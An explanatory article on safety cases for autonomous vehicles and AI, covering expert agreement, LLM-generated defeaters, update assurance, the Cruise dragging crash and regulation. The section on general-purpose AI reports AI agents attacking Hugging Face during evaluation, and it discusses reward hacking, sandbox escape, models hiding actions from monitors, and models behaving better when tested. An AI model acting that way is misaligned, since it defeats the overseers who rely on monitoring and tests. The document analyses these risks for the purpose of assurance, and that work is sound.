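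The two experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 per cent, on why the flaw mattered in the cruise control. Chance alone would have produced 57 per cent, because both gave mostly top marks. Two experts are too few to judge the whole profession, but a regulator who relies on one reviewer's opinion should expect another reviewer to differ.

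### Language models as authors and critics

A large language model generated the 171 defeaters. Researchers have tried to automate both the writing and the reviewing of safety cases because they take so much work, and the search for defeaters seems especially suitable. A model can produce hundreds of doubts with little effort and has no stake in the project, so a false alarm takes only the time someone needs to dismiss it. One of its defeaters for the cruise control was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the radar and machine learning, so engineers might not be able to predict how they would fail. That is a reasonable doubt, but it did not identify the claim it attacked, which was one of the experts' usual complaints.

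Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, looked for evidence that such tools work. They found 14 studies, of which eight tested efficacy in some way, and concluded that none had demonstrated it:

- Four quizzed a model about safety cases, for example on the elements of GSN. The answers are in manuals online, and knowing them is not the same as being able to build a sound argument.
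- Six checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, the model fully identified more than half of the defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, and so missed or only partly matched the rest.
- Some compared models or prompts with each other, which shows which is better but not whether any is good enough.

The published examples may also have been in the models' training data, and they were much smaller than a real safety case. Some of the "defeaters" were ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, that a hazard analysis should already contain. Graydon and Lehman doubt that using models would save much money, because the hard part of a safety case is thinking it through, not typing it. They also worry that people who supervise a model's output will think less carefully than people who write the argument themselves.

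Rohlinger and colleagues automated the next step, judging whether a defeater is any good. Their classifier reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true examples it found. But they trained it on defeaters that the two experts agreed about, so the score is weaker evidence of how well it judges difficult ones. The score also measures agreement with the experts' ratings, not whether a defeater reveals a real danger. Using a model to review a complete safety case is newer still, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) found no earlier approach that automated that task.

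Most of this research used models from the GPT-4 family. Current models are far more capable, so they would probably miss less than the old error rates suggest. It is still unclear how well people supervise them, and supervision could get worse with a better model because reviewers would see fewer obvious mistakes to keep them alert. For now, it is sensible to use a model as an extra critic whose suggestions a person has to answer. Graydon and Lehman suggest a cheaper alternative, giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters, and a fair trial would compare the two.

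### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

AI companies have begun to borrow the method for their models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the software company Hugging Face. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

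The proposal covers training, not deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it has three main parts:

- Alignment training: developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks.
- Containment: they should keep the model in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and have other models try to break out of it.
- Monitoring: a live system should detect dangerous actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically.

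Much of this fits the form of a safety case. Developers can state claims, assumptions and evidence for a training run as they would for a shuttle. The guidelines also call for recorded dissents, in which staff imagine in advance how the run could go wrong, and for a list of residual risks, both of which are close to defeaters. Research and safety leaders have to approve the run, although the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also require approval from the board and technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He considers the guidelines good but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, partly because they depend on listing the risks. The shuttle's safety case has the same weakness, because it assumes that the hazard analysis found every hazard.

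By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not meet its standards, which makes its process more credible than if it had never stopped a release.

The evidence in a safety case is much harder to transfer to a general-purpose model than the form is. A safety case covers deployment in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the hazards depend on that context. The shuttle operates on one street, but people use a general-purpose model to write code, give medical advice and operate other software, so its developer can't describe the context in a few lines. A safety case for one training run in a sealed sandbox is more manageable,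 so it is a good place to start.

Tests are also weaker evidence for AI models than for conventional control systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that evaluations before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. That is a reasonable response to a defeater, but the defeater also applies to every earlier safety case that relied on those evaluations. A shuttle brakes the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. The guidelines tell developers to measure this and to set thresholds that block further training. If a model behaves better under test, more tests of the same kind will only increase false confidence.

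OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. To use these layers in a safety case, it would need to know how often each one fails and how often they fail together. Suppose a model finds a gap in its sandbox in one run in a thousand, and the monitor misses one dangerous action in a hundred (both figures are invented). If the failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 100,000. But a model that is capable enough to find the gap may also be good at hiding its actions. If the monitor misses half of those cases, the figure is one in 2,000, fifty times as high. Developers can measure the monitor's average miss rate with ordinary tests, but they would need many real or realistic escapes to measure how often it misses one.

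## Keeping assurance valid after approval

The shuttle's safety case describes only one version of it. The assessor examined a particular program, trained network and set of brakes, all on one street. The approval still applies if a mechanic replaces a worn pump with an identical one, but a software update replaces a part with a different one, usually in every vehicle within days.

Changes were the main cause of a fifth of the incidents in the HSE's sample, so they deserve suspicion. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) reports that a series of workshops found an assurance argument to be useful only in its intended context, and that it should keep adapting as that context changes. *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems* (2023) criticises the certification strategies proposed for self-driving cars for dealing inadequately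 with changing software.

Leaving a system without updates can also be unsafe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends weighing the risk of an update against the risk of leaving the system as it is, since the second risk may be greater if someone has found a critical flaw. Suppose the shuttle's network is bad at detecting people on crutches, and that 1% of the people who step into a shuttle's path outside the hospital use them. Fifty shuttles would encounter about 200 people on crutches a year this way, so each month of extra checking before the repair would mean about 17 more encounters with the flawed version.

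### Retraining the network

The team adds 500 pictures of people on crutches to the training data and retrains the network. IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before a modification, to find out what the change could affect and which earlier steps the team has to repeat.

This is easy for some changes. If the programmers let the brake controller wait 0.2 seconds for data before it restarts, instead of 0.1, the traceability records lead to a few lines of code, their tests and the stopping distance, which could grow by 0.7 metres at full speed. For the retrained network, the records lead only to the claims that depend on it:

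| Part of the safety case | Does the retraining affect it? |
|---|---|
| Goal 2.1, the driving software rarely fails to brake | Yes. The 60,000 hours on the street belong to the old network |
| Goal 2.2, the checker is probably free of relevant faults | No, if its program, computer and sensors are unchanged |
| Goal 2.3, little can defeat both | Probably not, but a larger network might draw more power from a shared supply |
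| Goal 3, the shuttle rarely brakes hard without reason | Yes |

The separate checker therefore makes updates safer and reduces the work they require, because the proof about it still holds afterward. The analysis cannbe completed within Goal 2.1, however, because nobody can tell from the retrained network's weights which pedestrians it now handles differently. The software that decides when to brake may also depend on how the old network behaved, such as how long it took to settle on a classification.

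The team has to fall back on regression testing, which means repeating old tests to check that nothing has got worse. Suppose the old network failed 200 of 40,000 test pictures and the new one fails 160. The success rate has risen from 99.5 to 99.6 per cent, but the new network may have corrected 120 old failures and introduced 80 new ones, which machine learning researchers call negative flips. Suppose also that 300 of the test pictures show children half hidden by parked cars. If the old network failed three of these and the new one fails the same three plus 12 more, the failure rate for these pictures has risen from 1 to 5 per cent.

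Comparing the versions group by group would reveal this if someone has labelled the group and it is large enough. If the group has only 20 pictures, a network that fails on 5 per cent of these children would still have a 36 per cent chance of passing every test.

*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes a method that makes the safety argument part of each round of machine learning development. Some changes require more than a quick repair to the argument. For example, replacing a network that detects whole objects with one that labels every pixel would change the possible kinds of error, so the team would have to rework the argument. The method is meant mainly for early prototypes, when the design can still change freely.

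The last step is reapproval. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021 in countries that apply it, requires carmakers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, they must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, go back to the authority. The retrained network would clearly affect something the authority approved. The regulation covers how the maker handles the update but doesn't specify how much evidence a new network needs.

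### What the old version's record is worth

The old version has run for two years without a failure, and the team would like to count those hours in favour of the new one. Standards allow such "proven in use" arguments, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) points out in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that the guidelines don't specify how much weight to give the old evidence. In practice, assessors tend to count all of it or none.

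Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, use conservative Bayesian inference to find a defensible middle. They need a belief about the change itself: with probability φ, the new version is at least as safe as the old one, *however safe the old one really was*. They call this unconditional improvement. If the old version has an extremely long record without a failure, the lowest confidence that the new version meets its limit is

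φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

where p is the limit on failures per encounter, ε is a stricter goal, and n is the number of encounters the new version has had, all without a failure. When n is zero, the expression reduces to φ. So on the day of the release, the assessor can be as confident in the new version as in the claim that the change did no harm, and no more.

For Goal 2.1, the limit is one failure in 20,000 hours, or one in 2,000 encounters if someone steps into the path every ten hours. This example sets the stricter goal at one failure in 20,000 encounters. An assessor who ignores the old record and is 80 per cent confident that the new version meets the stricter goal needs about 3,500 failure-free encounters to become 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit. Fifty shuttles would take nine weeks to accumulate these. A long enough old record would give her that 95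 per cent confidence immediately if she can justify being 95 per cent confident that the update did no harm, but it adds nothing if she can justify only 80 per cent.

The argument now depends on φ and on whether the belief holds in this strong form. It does when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, because the new system then fails only in situations where the old one also failed, unless somebody made a mistake in the design or analysis. Retraining a network doesn't guarantee this, as the example of the half-hidden children showed. A retrained network is closer to Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues' second example, a replacement built separately by better methods. Experience may indicate that such replacements are usually safer than the systems they replace, but that is a weaker belief.

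Under the weaker belief, a better safety record for the old version lowers confidence in the new one past a certain point. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident overall that the new version is at least as safe. The least favourable prior assigns the other 10 per cent to the case in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one fails to meet its limit. Each hour that the old version ran safely makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and so makes this case more likely too.

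*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the approach to a vehicle whose software stays the same while the season changes. Difficult conditions make up 14 per cent of scenarios in winter and 9 per cent in summer, which supports 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones.

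That figure should be interpreted with care. The paper states the belief in its weaker form, omits the proof for brevity, and reports that the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The 2022 analysis implies that the benefit should eventually reverse, but the example stops at 1,000 winter scenarios, probably too early to show this. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so the exchange rate can't simply be applied to a retrained network.

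Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, extend the method to assessors who have some confidence that the design contains no faults. They find that evidence from the old version helps most while the new version has little operating experience. That is when a company most needs help, but also when a mistaken φ does the most damage.

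### Indicators tied to claims

The team can also keep checking the safety case after release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a shift towards arguments that look forwards, and so have to support the claim that the product will stay safe over future releases. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt and somebody has to act. UL 4600 relies on such indicators. For the shuttle, they might include:

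| Claim or assumption | What the team counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The driving software fails to brake at most once in 20,000 hours | Stops that the checker had to make for a real obstacle | Six in three months |
| The brakes achieve 4 m/s² on a dry road | Stops in which the wheels slipped although the rain sensor reported a dry road | One |
| The shuttle rarely brakes hard without reason | Hard stops with nothing in the path | Ten in three months |

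The first threshold is based on the number of failures expected in three months. Fifty shuttles run 50,000 hours in that time, so software that just meets its limit would fail 2.5 times on average, and the chance of six or more failures would be about 4 per cent. If an update tripled the failure rate, that chance would rise to about 76 per cent. The indicator would therefore probably detect such an update within a quarter, but it could easily miss one that raised the failure rate by only half.

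The second indicator would have detected the wet leaves without the street sweeper, because even an ordinary stop for a pedestrian needs more grip than the leaves provide.

Goal 2 has no useful indicator, because a fleet that only just met it would operate for decades before there was a failure to count. The team therefore has to monitor the claims that support Goal 2. Hazards missing from the safety case have no indicators either, which is a reason to read complaints from passengers and ambulance drivers as well.

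The counts also have to be matched to the software version that produced them. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that stores the software version, the driving conditions and the input data with every decision of a safety monitor. Without the version, a week of poor results from a new network can be missed because it is pooled with a month of good results from the old one.

### Releasing a change in stages

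A cautious team would first run the new network in "shadow mode", in which it processes the camera images on every shuttle while the old network stays in control. People then review the cases where the two disagree. This is cheap and adds no risk, but it can't show what would have happened if the new network had been driving.

Next, five shuttles might use the new network for a month with an attendant aboard. They would run about 1,700 hours and meet about 170 people in their path. By the test-time formula, 170 encounters without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure in 57 encounters, far short of the one in 2,000 that Goal 2.1 requires. This stage catches gross mistakes, but the rest of the evidence has to come from elsewhere or from running the full fleet, where Koopman's objection about unproven risk still applies.

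Waymo's recalls show that fleet updates can be fast but can also fall short. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software in both mispredicted how the truck would move. Waymo began releasing a correction nine days later and had updated the fleet by mid-January. A carmaker could hardly have repaired a mechanical defect in its cars that fast.

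In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin recorded 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software, but according to the district, at least five of the cases happened after the update. Any tests the update had passed did not reliably predict how the cars would behave around school buses in Austin. The district's bus cameras recorded the remaining failures, so data from outside Waymo served as the indicator that the problem persisted.

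### Changes agreed in advance

If a maker can predict how it will want to change a product, it can ask for permission at the start. US law has allowed this for medical devices since 2022, under what the Food and Drug Administration calls a predetermined change control plan. For devices that use AI, the plan has three parts. Applied to the shuttle, they would look like this:

1. A description of the planned changes. The team may retrain the network on new pictures from the same street, but may not add streets or raise the speed.
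2. A protocol for making and testing them. It fixes where the pictures come from, who labels them, which tests the network has to pass in each group of pedestrians, and how the team will release the update or withdraw it.
3. An assessment of their impact, including what could go wrong and how the protocol guards against it.

The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. An early example was Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound pictures of the heart. The agency authorised it with such a plan in February 2020.

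Setting the pass mark before anyone has seen the results helps because a team that has spent three months on a new network will be tempted to explain away poor results on half-hidden children. That is harder to do when the protocol rules out any update that worsens results for any group. But the plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and its tests are no better than other tests at establishing very low failure rates. The early authorisations show that a regulator will accept such plans. There is much less evidence on how devices perform after several rounds of updates under them.

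### Re-running the evidence

Companies that update software every few weeks can't wait months for each approval. In *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) conclude that traditional certification will no longer be practical at that pace. They suggest "assurance as a service", in which programs constantly query a robot to check that it still follows the rules. They make an exception for places with poor communications, such as underground mines.

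The same idea works for the evidence in a safety case. If engineers store every item with the exact versions of the code, data and tools that produced it, a computer can identify which items an update has made obsolete. After the retraining, it would leave the proof about the checker alone, rerun the 40,000 picture tests overnight, and flag the power supply for an engineer to recheck. It would also mark the 60,000 hours on the street as belonging to an older network, but it could not replace those hours overnight.

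Automation of this kind mainly prevents neglect. It would have been useful on the Nimrod, where people signed off the safety case with hazards still open. It can't show whether the tests were the right ones, and people may be less likely to ask when all the tests pass.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the *Consent Order* between Cruise and NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, the robotaxi braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

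The second movement was a safety function, designed to make the car pull over after a collision. According to Cruise, the car had classified this collision as an impact from the side. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) finds that the software lost track of the pedestrian after the other car hit her, and could not detect her under the car even though one camera had her legs partly in view. Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, but *Lessons* argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid it. It also names a simple rule that would have prevented the dragging: after hitting a person, the car should stay put until a human confirms that it is safe to move.

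An indicator based on past events would probably not have given a warning. Cruise later estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles, and its driverless cars had covered about 5 million. The hazard analysis was more likely to reveal the danger, because analysts using STPA look for unsafe commands such as moving the car with someone underneath.

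Cruise then failed to pass on what people knew. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that contractors on the remote assistance team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, while the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to review the affair, found that more than 100 employees knew before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission.

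According to that report, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. In the briefings, staff played or tried to play the full video, said nothing about the dragging, and expected officials to ask about it. In three meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, so its finding that Cruise intended to disclose everything rests mainly on the company's account. The firm did not assess whether the cars were safe.

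Cruise had to send NHTSA a report within one day and another after ten days, and it did not mention in either that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. It first included the dragging in a report dated 3 November, although it had given NHTSA the video on 3 October, before filing the one-day report. Cruise also found four earlier crash reports that needed more detail.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update a month after the crash. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. That November, it admitted in a criminal case to filing a false report and accepted a further $500,000 fine.

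The consent order also used several of the methods described above. For two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on:

- where its cars drove, how far, and whether anyone was aboard to take over
- each significant software update
- known traffic violations
- its safety indicators and their thresholds, including any that would require it to shrink its operations

The last item is unusual because a maker normally decides privately when its figures are bad enough to take cars off the road. The arrangement got little testing because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

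Oversight had mixed results. California acted within about three weeks, but only after an official at another agency had told its motor vehicle department about the dragging. A monitoring scheme in which the maker supplies all the information depends on the maker being honest even after a serious accident. Bus cameras, police reports and direct access to the vehicle's data are valuable because they reduce that dependence.

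### What the rules require in late 2026

The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, proposed approving an automated vehicle twice, once as a vehicle type and once for the place where it will run. Monitoring, responses to problems and control of changes would follow. Few jurisdictions have all of these steps. In the table below, a "safety management system" means the responsibilities and procedures through which a company manages safety.

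| Rules | Safety case | Safety management system | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft regulation on automated driving | Yes | Yes, with an audit | Yes, with reports to the authority |
| Great Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to detailed rules | Left to detailed rules | Yes |
| United States, federal | No | No | Crash reports |
| California, before the changes proposed in 2025 | No | No | Collision reports, and disengagements during testing |
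| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | Risk and quality management systems | Yes |

The UN draft comes closest to the process that HORIBA MIRA described. A working party approved it in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle regulations for a vote in June. UN regulations take about six months to enter into force after adoption, so carmakers could not use the new one before 2027. The United States doesn't take part in the system of mutual approvals behind such regulations, but a parallel text exists for countries outside that system.

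Great Britain's Act requires automated vehicles to be about as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and requires the government to monitor how they perform. It also directly addresses what happened at Cruise by making it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The government still has to write most of the detailed rules and expects the full system to start in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, it planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026, and our shuttle would probably run as one of these pilots.

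American carmakers still certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard sets how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA relies on its crash-reporting order, which it relaxed in June 2025, and on its power to investigate and demand recalls. In January 2025, it proposed a voluntary programme with independent reviews of safety cases and safety management systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require a safety case.

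California goes further because it issues permits and can suspend them. In 2025, its motor vehicle department proposed adding a safety case to the permit application. Since July 2026, a separate state law has allowed police to issue a notice to the maker when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the state a source of information besides the maker.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The delay matters less for road vehicles, because most of these duties don't apply to them directly. The European Commission is supposed to take the duties into account when it writes vehicle rules, and a separate EU regulation from 2022 already requires makers of fully automated vehicles to have a safety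 management system and report on vehicles in service. If a system that the Act does cover keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't require a new assessment. This is similar to the American plans for medical devices.

### Small makers and overstretched regulators

Much of the cost of an update is the same for fifty vehicles as for three thousand. If checking an update costs £200,000 (an invented figure), the shuttle company pays £4,000 for each of its fifty vehicles, while the larger company pays about £67 for each of its three thousand. With monthly updates, the shuttle company would spend £48,000 per vehicle a year.

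The difference in how quickly fleets can gather evidence is at least as serious. Supporting Goal 2.1 afresh requires 60,000 operating hours without a failure, which would take fifty shuttles nearly four months. Three thousand vehicles working the same hours each day would take less than two days. Rules that require fresh operating evidence for every version therefore favour large fleets, even if no one intends them to.

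Small makers can reduce the burden by updating less often, buying a checker that someone else has already had assessed, and keeping to one street, where a few hundred track and road tests cover a larger share of what the vehicle will meet. Regulators could help by accepting shared test scenarios and advance plans for routine changes. Lowering the standard of evidence for small companies would be harder to defend, because pedestrians face the same danger whoever built the shuttle.

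Regulators are short of skilled people too. Devitt and colleagues argue that certifiers need more technical and computing skill, and Topcu and colleagues found that arguably no academic programme teaches the necessary mix of subjects. The newer methods increase the demand for such people, because someone at the agency has to decide whether six checker stops in three months is a sensible threshold, whether a retraining protocol tests the right groups, and whether 95 per cent is a believable figure for φ. The FAA relies on approved employees of the manufacturers, but that solution would be hard to propose for robotaxis after Cruise.
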